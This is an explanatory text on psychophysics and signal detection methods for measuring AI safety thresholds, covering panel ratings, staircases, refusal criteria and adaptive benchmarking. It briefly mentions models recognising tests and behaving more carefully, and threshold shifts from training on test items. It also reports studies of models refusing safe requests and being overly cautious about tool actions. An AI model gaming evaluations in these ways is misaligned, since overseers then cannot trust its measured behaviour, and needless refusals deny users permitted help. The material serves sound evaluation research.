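Researchers often use the two-in-a-row rule by default. A developer who copied it would be choosing a 70.7% threshold, 7 points more permissive than the 50% one, perhaps without noticing. Anyone who reports a threshold from a staircase should therefore also report the rule it used.

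Reversing the two-in-a-row rule, so that the score rises only after two "acceptable" votes, gives the 29.3% point, which is 53 on the panel's curve. The developer can also estimate the slope by running both rules. For a logistic curve, β is the distance between the two points divided by 1.76, which here is (67 − 53)/1.76, or about 8.

Reaching 90% with a sequence rule would take seven "unacceptable" votes in a row, which is slow. A weighted staircase moves after every vote, but its upward and downward steps differ in size. It settles where p × (step down) = (1 − p) × (step up), so for the 90% point the upward step must be nine times the downward one. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) describes this method for tasks with two alternatives, where a simple one-up-one-down staircase settles at 50% correct, the same as guessing.

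### Picking the most informative item

Bayesian methods choose each stimulus using all the previous responses, whereas a staircase uses only the last one or the last few. The experimenter starts with a probability for each possible threshold and updates these probabilities after every response. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, places the next trial at the current best estimate of the threshold. The Psi method picks the trial expected to leave the least uncertainty about both the threshold and the slope.

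Suppose the developer thinks thresholds of 50, 60 and 70 are equally likely, and a panellist rejects an answer scoring 60. The chance of that rejection is 78% if the threshold is 50, 50% if it is 60 and 22% if it is 70, so the probabilities of the three thresholds change from a third each to 52%, 33% and 15%. Their weighted average falls from 60 to 56, and a method like QUEST would next choose an answer scoring about 56. If the developer had shown an answer scoring 20 instead, the panellist would almost certainly have accepted it, and the probability of each threshold would have stayed close to a third.

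The calculation needs an assumed curve to turn thresholds into probabilities. If the curve's slope is wrong, or the method makes no allowance for careless clicks, one odd vote can set the next several trials at the wrong level. Levitt expected the calculation to be only modestly more efficient than a well-designed staircase when only one quantity varies, with larger gains in more complicated experiments. A staircase assumes only that the response becomes more likely as the level rises over the range tested.

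### Caution and false alarms

Caution can raise a person's threshold, as it did for the observers in the 1942 light experiment. In a staircase, a cautious person misses more faint targets, and each miss makes the next target stronger. If every trial contains a target, the experimenter cannot tell this caution from poor eyesight.

Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026), in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, measured how much this matters. They tested 74 people and analysed the results of 69. Each person saw a checkerboard for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to report whether it contained grey circles. In the classic two-in-a-row staircase, every checkerboard had circles. In the corrected version, each block of ten trials included five empty checkerboards. After each block, the researchers averaged the person's accuracy on the boards with circles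 and their accuracy on the empty boards. They made the circles fainter if this average was above 70% and stronger if it was below.

The classic staircase gave an average threshold of 44 on the study's contrast scale, compared with 33 for the corrected one. The researchers then tested everyone at both levels, with circles in half the trials. People were right 84% of the time at the classic threshold and 71% at the corrected one. At the classic threshold, 49% of people scored 90% or more, so the circles were much too easy for them.

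Most of the gap comes from a difference in targets. The classic staircase targets the threshold at which people detect about 71% of circles. At that threshold, people also reported circles on about 8% of empty boards, so a staircase that hit its target exactly would have produced an accuracy of about 81%. It would have failed a test with a target accuracy of 70% despite working as designed.

The paper's supplement, *Validation at 90% Target Accuracy*, has better evidence that caution itself moves the threshold. The researchers simulated observers who were all 70% accurate at a contrast of 33 but gave false alarms on 5%, 20% or 35% of empty trials. The classic staircase put their thresholds at 40, 37 and 32, respectively, while the corrected one gave about 33 for all three groups. The simulation favours the corrected method because the researchers matched the observers on the same accuracy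 measure that this method uses. Extreme caution lowers that accuracy even when eyesight stays the same, so the correction reduces the effect of caution but does not remove it.

Adding empty trials alone was not enough. Tarasi and colleagues showed a fixed set of contrasts with empty boards mixed in and fitted a curve afterwards, and accuracy at the resulting threshold was again 84%. The false alarms have to affect the choice of the next level, or at least the calculation of the threshold.

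A sound answer is the chatbot developer's equivalent of an empty checkerboard. If pharmacists put a dosing error into half of the answers and ask panellists to find it, every answer has a correct label, and the developer should count false alarms as Tarasi and colleagues did. If panellists are instead asked which answers they find acceptable, their readiness to object is part of what the developer wants to measure, so the developer should not correct for it. Sound answers still help identify panellists who reject everything.

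### Building a severity ladder

A staircase over AI answers needs a set of answers ranked by severity before the voting starts. Ranking them by the automated judge's danger score takes little effort, but one badly scored answer can make the staircase reverse direction at the wrong point. A better ranking would come from a separate group of people who compare answers in pairs and say which is more dangerous. The developer could then drop any answer whose rank they disagree on. All the answers in the set should contain the same kind of error and be similar in length and tone.

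For some errors the developer can use a physical scale. The answers in one ladder might overstate the safe daily limit of paracetamol by 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. These steps are equal ratios, like the doses in the toxicology test. Panellists would need to see the correct limit, since many people don't know it. The threshold would be a percentage overstatement, which a pharmacist could interpret much more easily than a danger score of 60.

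Each rung needs several answers, for the same reason the explosives engineer needs new samples. The twelve-vote run used four answers scoring 60 and four scoring 65. If each panellist completes two runs, the middle rungs need about eight answers each. The people who ranked the answers should not vote on them, because they have already seen them side by side.

The developer should also mix in catch trials, which are answers with an obvious label, and leave them out of the up-and-down rule. The developer can use sound answers to detect people who object to everything, and plainly dangerous ones to detect people who aren't reading and to help estimate the lapse rate.

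The panel can share one staircase, with a different person voting each time, or each panellist can have a separate one. Separate staircases take more votes but can explain a shallow curve. If the twenty personal thresholds range from 40 to 80, the panellists disagree with one another. If the thresholds are all close to 60 but each person's votes are erratic, the panellists are individually unsure.

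### Order effects and drifting standards

A panellist who works out the rule can predict the next answer. After rejecting three in a row, they expect a milder one and may judge it leniently. Levitt's remedy is to run two or more staircases at once and choose at random which one supplies the next trial. The developer could start one at 80 and another at 40, which would also show whether the starting score affects the estimate.

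People's judgments can depend on what they have just seen, even if they never notice the staircase rule. For example, the paracetamol answer may look harmless straight after the insulin answer. Levitt describes a test for a related problem, where one response affects the next. The experimenter runs two identical staircases, drawing the next trial from the first after a "yes" and from the second after a "no". If one response doesn't affect the next, the two staircases should give the same threshold. For one listener trying to detect a faint tone, the thresholds differed by about 1 decibel. The developer can run the same test on a panel to measure the effect in danger points.

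A panellist's standards can also drift over a session. After reading a hundred bad answers, they may become harder to shock, or may tire and start accepting everything. The method of constant stimuli relies on a fixed curve, so it would blend the early and late standards. In a staircase, the scores rise as the panellist becomes more lenient, so the developer can see the drift by comparing early reversals with late ones, though an average over the whole run would still hide it. If the drift is large, shorter sessions with more panellists are safer.

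Repeating the measurement on another day also helps check the threshold. When 25 people took the corrected staircase twice, Tarasi and colleagues found almost identical group averages of 36.1 and 36.3. Individual thresholds were less stable, with a correlation of 0.78 between people's first and second results. A developer can therefore trust a panel's average threshold more than one panellist's.

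### Language models as observers

A developer can also run a staircase on a model's refusals, making requests more harmful until the model refuses and milder until it complies. Each request should go in a new conversation, because a series of increasingly harmful requests in one conversation is likely to change how the model responds to the next one.

Models often give the same response each time to a given request, as Gondil's tests showed. If a model always complies below some rung of a ladder and always refuses above it, the developer can replace the staircase with a binary search, testing the middle rung, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This finds the boundary among 64 rungs in six requests. But the result applies only to that ladder. A model might refuse early on questions about poisons and late on questions about fraud, so the developer would need many ladders and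 should report how much the boundaries vary.

Models can also adapt to a test over time. If a developer trains a new version on the test requests or similar ones, its refusal threshold may move on the test but not elsewhere. The same can happen if a model recognises a test and behaves more carefully. Adaptive tests may be more vulnerable to this because they reuse the same few informative items. The developer can keep some ladders secret, replace them regularly, and compare the results with those from newly written requests.

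Staircases that move up and down a severity scale still seem to be rare in published work on language models. One likely reason is that model responses are cheap, so researchers have less need to save trials than they would with a paid panel. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fixed the number of trials in advance. It resampled earlier data from ten models to see how precise its estimates would be with designs of different sizes, and found little benefit in exceeding the chosen size. Researchers can sometimes get more than a yes or no from each trial. Kumaran and colleagues read the scores that the model gave to each possible answer before it responded, which showed how strongly it favored one answer for every pair of images.

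Adaptive testing is more common in benchmarking, where researchers compare many models on a large set of questions. Hofmann and colleagues introduced one method in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), and *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies adaptive testing to medical questions. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues extended Hofmann's method to six safety benchmarks. They first used other models' results to estimate each item's difficulty and its discrimination, a, which is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. The program then tests a new model one item at a time, always picking the item with the largest a²P(1 − P), where P is the estimated chance of a safe response. As with the panel, an item is most useful when its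 outcome is hard to predict.

Choosing items well sometimes greatly reduced the number needed. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, six well-chosen items per model ranked ten new models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Six random items gave 0.73. On HarmBench, however, random items did as well as chosen ones. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items gave a correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive method reached only 0.82 after 3,000.

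A pass-fail decision requires more than a good ranking, since six items might show that version A is safer than version B without showing whether either fails on more than 5% of answers. The raw failure rate on the chosen items would not help, because the program picks items that the model is about as likely to fail as to pass. The developer would have to convert the model's estimated ability back into a failure rate on the full benchmark, and check that the conversion is accurate near the 5% limit. Spagliardi and colleagues also reduced graded harm judgments to safe or unsafe before fitting their statistical model, so someone had chosen the cut-off for calling a response unsafe before the adaptive test began.

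## Sensitivity and criterion

A panellist who labels many answers unacceptable may be good at spotting dangerous advice, or may just object to a lot. The share of "unacceptable" votes can be the same in both cases. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from statistical decision theory in the 1950s, separates these two possibilities. Sensitivity is how well an observer tells true failures from sound cases, and the criterion is how much evidence the observer demands before saying "fail". Measuring them requires both failures and sound cases, which serve the same purpose as the empty checkerboards in the staircase experiment.

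### Two raters with the same ability

Suppose pharmacists prepare 200 chatbot answers, planting a dosing error in 100 and checking that the other 100 are sound. Two panellists, Ana and Ben, each read all 200 and fail any answer they think contains an error.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Failures called "fail" (hits) | 90 | 70 |
| Failures passed (misses) | 10 | 30 |
| Sound answers called "fail" (false alarms) | 30 | 10 |
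| Sound answers passed (correct rejections) | 70 | 90 |

Ana catches more errors than Ben but raises three times as many false alarms. Each labels 160 answers correctly, so both have a balanced accuracy of 80%.

In signal detection theory, each answer gives the reader some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The evidence from sound answers forms a bell curve around a low average, and the evidence from failures forms another around a higher average. The two curves overlap because some sound answers look suspicious and some errors are hard to see. The reader picks a point on the evidence scale and fails every answer above it, but will misjudge some answers wherever that point is.

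Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the reader's chosen point relative to the midpoint between the averages. If H is the hit rate and FA is the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it. Half of the area lies below the average, so z(0.5) is 0, and 90% lies below a point 1.282 standard deviations above the average, so z(0.9) is 1.282. For Ana, z(0.9) is 1.282 and z(0.3) is −0.524, so her d′ is 1.282 + 0.524 = 1.81 and her c is −½(1.282 − 0.524) = −0.38. For Ben, z(0.7) is 0.524 and z(0.1) is −1.282, which gives the same d′ of 1.81 and a c of +0.38.

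Ana and Ben are equally good at telling failures from sound answers, but Ana objects on less evidence. If the developer wants fewer false alarms from her, asking her to be surer before objecting would be enough, though she would then miss more errors. Teaching her more about doses could reduce both kinds of mistake, because it would raise her d′. (Which criterion is best depends on how costly each kind of mistake is.)

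An observer with higher sensitivity can still be wrong more often. When Gondil asked models to predict their own refusals, Llama 3.1 405B had a d′ of 3.29, compared with 2.40 for GPT-5.2, yet Llama made more wrong predictions. Its criterion was −0.86, so it predicted refusal much too readily. With a criterion of zero, the same d′ would give a balanced accuracy of about 95%, whereas 80% of Llama's predictions were right.

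### The ROC curve

If Ana became stricter or more lenient without getting any better at spotting errors, her hits and false alarms would rise and fall together. With a d′ of 1.81, the theory predicts these pairs:

| Criterion | False alarms | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 54% | 97% |
| −0.38 (Ana) | 30% | 90% |
| 0 | 18% | 82% |
| +0.38 (Ben) | 10% | 70% |
| +1.00 | 3% | 46% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots hits against false alarms for every possible criterion. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* explains that the curve always runs from the corner where the observer never says "fail" to the corner where the observer always does. For an observer who guesses, the curve is the straight diagonal between those corners. Greater sensitivity bows the curve further above the diagonal.

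The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes sensitivity across all criteria. Ana and Ben each have an AUC of 0.90, so if the developer picked one failure and one sound answer at random, the failure would look worse to each of them 90% of the time.

The developer can get several points on the curve from one panellist by asking for confidence ratings, such as "surely sound", "probably sound", "probably wrong" and "surely wrong". Counting only "surely wrong" as a fail gives the hits and false alarms for a strict criterion. Also counting "probably wrong" gives the point for a more lenient criterion, and also counting "probably sound" gives a third point.

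### Is there a sensory threshold?

Before signal detection theory, many psychologists thought of a threshold as a real barrier in the mind. In the version known as high-threshold theory, a failure either crosses the barrier, in which case the observer detects it, or it leaves no trace. Sound cases never cross. If the observer detects a failure with probability p and otherwise guesses "fail" with probability g, then

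H = p + (1 − p)g and FA = g

The psychometric function with a guess rate also has this form, so a researcher who uses the false-alarm rate as the guess rate assumes a barrier of this kind.

Solving for p gives (H − FA)/(1 − FA), which is 86% for Ana and 67% for Ben. Ana is therefore the better detector under high-threshold theory, although the two raters are equally good under signal detection theory.

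An experimenter can decide between the theories by asking Ben to relax his standard until he raises 30 false alarms. High-threshold theory predicts 77 hits, because under that theory the extra "fail" responses are guesses. Signal detection theory predicts 90 hits. Across many criteria, the ROC is a straight line under high-threshold theory and a curve under signal detection theory.

Human observers in experiments on vision, hearing and memory usually produce curves. Generations of psychophysicists came to prefer signal detection theory for this reason, according to *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*. Mice near the limit of their vision give a similar result. In *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, estimates made with signal detection theory did not depend on the animals' response bias,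 but high-threshold estimates did.

Swets (1961), in *Is There a Sensory Threshold?*, presented the dispute to readers of *Science*. Random activity in the nervous system can produce a sensation without any stimulus, so it is hard to see how a weak stimulus could fall below a threshold that this activity sometimes crosses on its own. Swets and others allowed that there might be a very low threshold within that background noise, far below the thresholds that experimenters normally report.

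Some memory researchers still defend a model with two barriers, one for recognizing old items and one for recognizing new ones. It fits Ana's and Ben's results as well as signal detection theory does. Under this model, each rater would recognize 60% of failures and 60% of sound answers with certainty. On the rest, Ana would guess "fail" three-quarters of the time and Ben a quarter. The two models disagree most about very strict raters. If Ben wrongly failed only 1% of sound answers, he would catch about 61% of failures according to the two-barrier model and 30% according to signal detection theory. Two raters with one pair of rates each are not enough to show which model is right.

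Sanford and Halberda (2023), in *Successful Discrimination of Tiny Numerical Differences*, tested whether some differences in number are too small for people to detect. Participants saw two clouds of dots and said which had more. The hardest comparison was 50 dots against 51, where most people feel they can only guess. Across 410 people and nearly 23,000 judgments, they were right 51.3% of the time, which is a small but statistically clear improvement on chance. People who saw the clouds one after the other scored 52.0%. Those who saw them side by side, for half the total viewing time, scored 50.5%, which was not distinguishable from chance.

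Sanford and Halberda also compared a smooth curve with one in which people give up and guess below some difference. The smooth curve fit better for 398 of the 410 people, after a penalty for the other curve's extra parameter. When they fitted everyone's data together, the best-fitting giving-up point was about 250 dots against 251. The data are therefore consistent with a tiny threshold, but not with one near the differences that researchers had described as the limit, such as 8 against 9.

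Most people still believe that differences eventually become too small to tell apart. In *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law* (2023), Sanford and Halberda surveyed 37 psychology students and 100 online workers, and 72.5% to 94.4% agreed with this, depending on the question and the group. At least 96% in every group said they would be purely guessing if they had to feel which of two bags of 3,000 grains of sand had gained or lost one grain. The theory predicts that they would be right 50.08% of the time, although it would take more than a million trials to distinguish this from chance. There could still be a threshold for conscious experience, because people can choose correctly slightly more than half the time while feeling that they are guessing.

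Some textbooks still define the just noticeable difference as the smallest difference that people can detect, without tying it to a chosen success rate.

A developer can run into the same confusion when claiming to have found the point at which answers become failures. On the panel's curve, 47% of votes reject an answer scoring 59 and 53% reject one scoring 61. The 50% point at 60 is a useful summary, but the rejection rate rises gradually through it. The point also depends on the panel's criterion. If the developer told the panellists that the users were teenagers, it might fall from 60 to 50 even though the panellists were no better or worse at telling the answers apart.

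Chance performance in a small test does not show that an error is undetectable. Suppose panellists try to pick out the answer that overstates a dose by 5%, and do no better than guessing in 200 trials. That result is consistent with a true success rate from about 43% to 57%. Even a rate slightly above chance could matter for a chatbot with millions of users.

### What changes a model's refusals

When researchers apply the same calculation to refusals, a refused unsafe request is a hit and a refused safe request is a false alarm. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

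In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026), Gupta and Tanwisuth used this method to test 13 models with 72 system prompts. The prompts came in eight families, such as "answer directly", "refuse harmful requests" and "ask when the intent is unclear". Each family had vague versions, explicit versions, and explicit versions with a fallback rule for uncertain cases. The requests stayed the same throughout. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones.

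The average criterion fell from 0.553 with prompts that favored answering to 0.302 with prompts that favored refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. At a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, this change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. Prompt family also affected d′, but less and with no consistent pattern across models. Prompt family accounted for 29% of the variation in the criterion that other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for d′.

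Clearer instructions had a similar effect. The average criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with a fallback rule, while average d′ was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. These results suggest that a more detailed safety prompt mostly makes the model readier to refuse, not better at recognizing harmful requests. A developer who sees more harmful requests refused after adding detail to the prompt should check how many safe requests the model now refuses too.

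The results for the three frontier models are much weaker evidence. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests. All 13 models shared a set of 20 safe requests and 8 unsafe ones. A model that refused all eight unsafe requests and no safe ones in a single pass would have a d′ of 3.57, after the usual correction that keeps perfect scores from giving an infinite d′. Answering one of the eight would lower its d′ to 2.95, a bigger difference than the gap between Astra's reported 3.14 and Opus's 2.88. Repeating the requests under many prompts makes the estimates steadier, but it doesn't make eight unsafe requests representative of the rest. The main finding doesn't depend on these models, since the ten open models alone showed the same pattern.

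Content-free changes to the input can also move the criterion, c, which Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the refusal threshold in the title of *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They attached a plain white picture to requests that never mentioned one. They tested 17 open models on 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. They ran some models with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

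The blank image clearly shifted the criterion in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 refuse more and 7 refuse less. The largest changes in refusal rates were in these two models:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, text only | 61.8% | 20.9% | 1.11 | +0.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | 1.12 | +1.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, text only | 90.1% | 40.0% | 1.54 | −0.52 |
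| Qwen3-VL-2B, blank image | 96.8% | 74.1% | 1.21 | −1.25 |

The change in the LLaVA model was almost entirely a shift in criterion. It refused less than half as many harmful requests with the image as without it, but its refusals still separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before. A test with only harmful requests would have made it look as if the model had become worse at recognizing harm. Across the 22 settings, d′ showed no clear change in 11, fell in 8 and rose in 3.

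A photograph had much the same effect as the blank image, but adding text of the same length mostly did not. Zhang and colleagues also checked the result without assuming bell curves, by counting how many requests changed from answered to refused and how many from refused to answered. In all 14 settings where refusals clearly changed for both harmless and harmful requests, the two sets moved in the same direction. A developer whose model accepts images therefore needs to measure refusals with images attached, even for requests unrelated to the images.

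A shift in the criterion c is not enough to identify its cause. The picture could make a model more willing to refuse at a given level of apparent risk, or it could make every request look riskier by the same amount. Both would change the hits and false alarms in the same way.

### Grading the evidence by rule

Refusal tests usually label each request either safe or unsafe. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (October 2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues built questions with graded evidence to study when models treat an action as worth taking. Their motivating example resembles the case of Ana and Ben. On a benchmark that tests when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

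Each question in the new test describes an object in some state and asks whether using a certain tool on it is wise. For example, if a room is two steps too dry, a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings it back to normal, so the evidence score is +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps would leave the room five steps too dry instead of two, so the score is −3. Language models described what each tool does, but a fixed rule computed the scores and counted an action as right if its score was above zero.

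The researchers put 1,880 of these questions to 44 open models and fitted

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(E − τ)))

Here E is the evidence score, the slope a measures sensitivity, and the criterion is τ, the score at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve is the same kind as the panel's, but its scale comes from a rule instead of an automated judge.

The responses were closer to a step than to a smooth rise. In 19 of the 21 models with the best-measured criteria, the share of yes answers jumped between −1 and 0, and no model had a reliably higher share at +3 than at +1. The answers depended on whether a tool would make things worse, and hardly at all on how much it would help. The models accepted actions with a score of 0, which left things no better, about as often as helpful ones. All the questions with that score involved a tool that slightly overshot the target, so the step might be in a different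 place for other kinds of useless action.

A signal detection observer whose internal evidence reflected only the direction of a change would produce the same step and could still have any criterion, so the step should not be read as the barrier of high-threshold theory. The typical model said yes to only about half of the helpful actions, so the step was also far from a change from "never" to "always". Nine of the 21 models did not reach 50% yes responses at any score, and their τ comes from extrapolating the fitted curve beyond their observed responses. Dong and colleagues therefore relied only on the sign of τ and on how the models ranked.

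By that measure, 18 of the 21 models were too cautious about answering "yes". The researchers asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", and found that some of these models were biased toward the word "no" itself. This bias explained nearly all of the apparent caution in four of the 16 models tested this way. The other 12 were still cautious after the researchers corrected for it.

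Dong and colleagues then tried to change the criterion alone. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to answering yes, and pushed the activity that way while the model ran. Next they trained an ordinary copy of the model to imitate the pushed version. Separately, they trained models on the correct answers:

| | Original a | Original τ | a after imitation | τ after imitation | a after training on answers | τ after training on answers |
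|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | +2.33 | 0.55 | −2.11 | 1.09 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | +1.88 | 0.73 | +0.86 | 1.22 | +0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | +2.17 | 0.35 | +0.30 | 1.56 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | +3.47 | 0.42 | +0.19 | 1.16 | +0.08 |

Imitation made all four models more likely to say yes, with no statistically significant change in sensitivity. However, the data for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-24B were too noisy to rule out a meaningful change. Accuracy on new questions rose by only one to five points. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, because the models became better at telling good actions from bad ones. Their criteria also moved close to zero.

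The more willing models were also readier to act on six other benchmarks. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points on tests where a model had been too cautious, and usually fell or stayed about the same where it had already been too willing. A developer therefore has to measure a model's criterion on the task in question before deciding which way to move it.

### When failures vary more than sound cases

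The formulas for d′ and c assume that the evidence is equally spread out for failures and sound cases. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption for three small models answering trivia and other factual questions. It also tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, acts like a criterion. In experiments with people, changing the rewards for hits and false alarms moves the criterion without affecting sensitivity.

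Each model answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Correct answers counted as signals. The evidence was the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens in its answer, a measure of how probable the wording was under the model. Cacioli divided this scale into 20 levels to draw a full ROC curve for each model, question set and temperature.

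Raising the temperature from the lowest setting to the highest increased sensitivity, measured by AUC, by between 0.071 and 0.146 and also moved the criterion. Higher temperatures did not add to the models' knowledge. One version of Llama 3 went from 59.2% correct to 33.6% on one set of questions while its AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857. Changing the reward for a person judging a flash doesn't change the flash, but raising a model's temperature may change its answers, so the cases being judged change along with the criterion.

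The automatic scoring adds some uncertainty. In a human check of 1,200 judgments, it had a missed-match rate of 30.1%, meaning it often marked correct answers wrong, mostly because they were wordy or used an unlisted name. Cacioli argues that this affects all temperatures equally because the same questions produce the same wordy answers, but that is hard to reconcile with the finding that temperature changes the answers.

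The signal and noise spreads were unequal in every condition. The test is to plot z(H) against z(FA) for several criteria. Equal spreads give a straight line with a slope of 1, and a slope below 1 means that the signals vary more than the noise. Cacioli's slopes were mostly between 0.52 and 0.84, compared with about 0.80 for people in memory experiments. Correct answers varied more than wrong ones, ranging from very familiar material to material near the limit of the models' knowledge.

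A low slope would undo the comparison between Ana and Ben. Suppose blatant and subtle errors make the failures vary so much that the slope is 0.6. As Ana becomes stricter, her rates would be:

| Ana's false alarms | Ana's hits | d′ from the standard formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 1.81 |
| 10% | 80% | 2.11 |
| 1% | 58% | 2.53 |

Her apparent sensitivity rises although only her criterion has moved. With 10% false alarms she would catch 80 errors, whereas Ben catches 70, so she is the better rater after all. Researchers correct for this with a measure called d_a, which includes the slope, s:

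d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

With a slope of 0.6, d_a is 1.94 for Ana and 1.57 for Ben. The developer cannot calculate the slope from one pair of rates per person, which is a good reason to collect confidence ratings.

The refusal studies have the same weakness, because they calculate d′ and c from single pairs of rates with the equal-spread formulas. Qwen3-VL-2B's d′ appeared to fall from 1.54 to 1.21 when it saw the blank image. A line through its two points on the z(H)–z(FA) plot has a slope of 0.63, well within Cacioli's range. If that is the model's true slope, its sensitivity did not change. Gupta and Tanwisuth drew an ROC curve for each model, but they calculated its shape from the average d′ under the equal-spread assumption, so their curves cannot test that assumption.

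### When the answer key may be wrong

Ana's measured d′ also depends on whether the pharmacists are right about which answers contain errors. Suppose they mislabel 10% of the failures as sound and 10% of the sound answers as failures, and that their mistakes are independent of hers. Her measured hit rate falls to 84% and her false-alarm rate rises to 36%, so her measured d′ is 1.35 instead of 1.81. Even a perfect rater would score only 2.56. A rater who scored much higher would probably be making the same mistakes as the pharmacists.

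A pharmacist can look up whether a dose is wrong, but whether a request is unsafe is often a matter of policy or opinion. If the developer uses the majority vote of another panel as the answer key, d′ measures how well a rater agrees with that panel. Gondil's study avoids this problem because the model's later behaviour shows whether its prediction was right, although someone still has to decide what counts as a refusal.

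Refusal studies also need someone to label the responses. Gupta and Tanwisuth had a small language model sort them into six kinds, and a human rater agreed with the final label on 72 of 105 responses from the frontier models. Most of the disagreements involved "safe help", in which a model avoids the dangerous part of a request and offers something else. Zhang and colleagues needed only a choice between refused and answered, and their two automated judges agreed on 95.3% of responses. (Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so their labels still need checking against people's.)

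Sorting responses into only two categories can also hide good behaviour. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only plain refusals as "fail" in their signal detection analysis, so a model that met an unsafe request with a clarifying question or a safe alternative scored a miss. Clarifying responses were common, and prompts that encouraged questions raised their share from 32.3% to 47.4%. The study's d′ measures how well plain refusals separate safe from unsafe requests, so a model could recognize danger better than its d′ suggests.

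### Comparing criteria across benchmarks

Because c is measured from the midpoint between failures and sound cases, it changes when the failures get easier or harder to spot. Suppose Ben takes two more tests and uses exactly the same standard in both, so that he rejects 10% of sound answers each time. One test has blatant errors and the other has subtle ones:

| | Blatant errors | Subtle errors |
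|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 10% | 10% |
| Hits | 96% | 39% |
| d′ | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| c | −0.22 | +0.78 |

He looks slightly too ready to object to the blatant errors and very cautious about the subtle ones. A model could likewise have a negative c on one safety benchmark and a positive c on another without any change in how it decides. Differences in d′ across benchmarks are no easier to interpret. Gondil found that GPT-5.2's d′ was 1.78 for requests it nearly always answered and 0.51 for those it refused 20% to 40% of the time.

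Dong and colleagues designed their computed scale to solve this problem by putting zero in the same place for every question and model. The scale works within their test, but a model's τ there did not consistently predict its c elsewhere; on the tool-calling benchmark, the correlation across models was −0.01. A safety developer would need a comparable scale for the harm in question, such as the percentage by which an answer overstates a dose. Without one, comparisons of criteria are safest when every condition uses the same items, as in the system-prompt and blank-image studies.

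## Placing the cut-off by the costs of error

Ana and Ben have the same sensitivity, but Ana catches more errors and Ben blocks fewer sound answers. Their test results don't show which of them the developer should imitate, because the better criterion depends on how common errors are in the chatbot's everyday answers and on how much worse it is to release an error than to block a sound answer.

### What the panel's threshold leaves out

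The panel's 50% point doesn't reflect this information either, because the panellists say which answers they find acceptable without knowing how often dangerous answers occur or what happens to the people who read them. Telling them might not be enough, since people who classify cases often give base rates too little weight, though they don't ignore them, according to *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*.

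*Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model of memory judgments in which people place their criterion between the weakest and strongest cases they expect to see. A panel that worked this way might set its cut-off near 60 after reading answers that scored from 20 to 100. It would set a lower cut-off if the developer had picked milder answers, although the risk to users would be the same.

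Professional experience does not guarantee a sensible criterion either. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a 1970s US Air Force study in which 121 technicians used ultrasound to look for cracks in 149 metal specimens. The technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Averaging their thresholds would not have shown how cautious an inspector of aircraft wings should be.

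### Deriving the best criterion

Suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing, a false alarm costs C_FA and a miss costs C_miss. A reader looks at an answer and finds some amount of evidence, x, that it contains an error. The average cost of each verdict is

cost of "fail" = P(sound | x) × C_FA

cost of "pass" = P(failure | x) × C_miss

Here P(sound | x) is the probability that an answer with that much evidence against it is sound. "Fail" is the cheaper verdict when

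P(failure | x) / P(sound | x) > C_FA / C_miss

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the odds of a failure before anyone reads the answer, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely that evidence is to come from a failure than from a sound answer. The reader should therefore object when the likelihood ratio is above

LR* = [P(sound) / P(failure)] × [C_FA / C_miss]

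Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who published it in 1954 in a version that also counts the benefits of correct verdicts. For two bell curves of equal spread, the likelihood ratio at criterion c is exp(d′ × c), so the best criterion is

c* = ln(LR*) / d′

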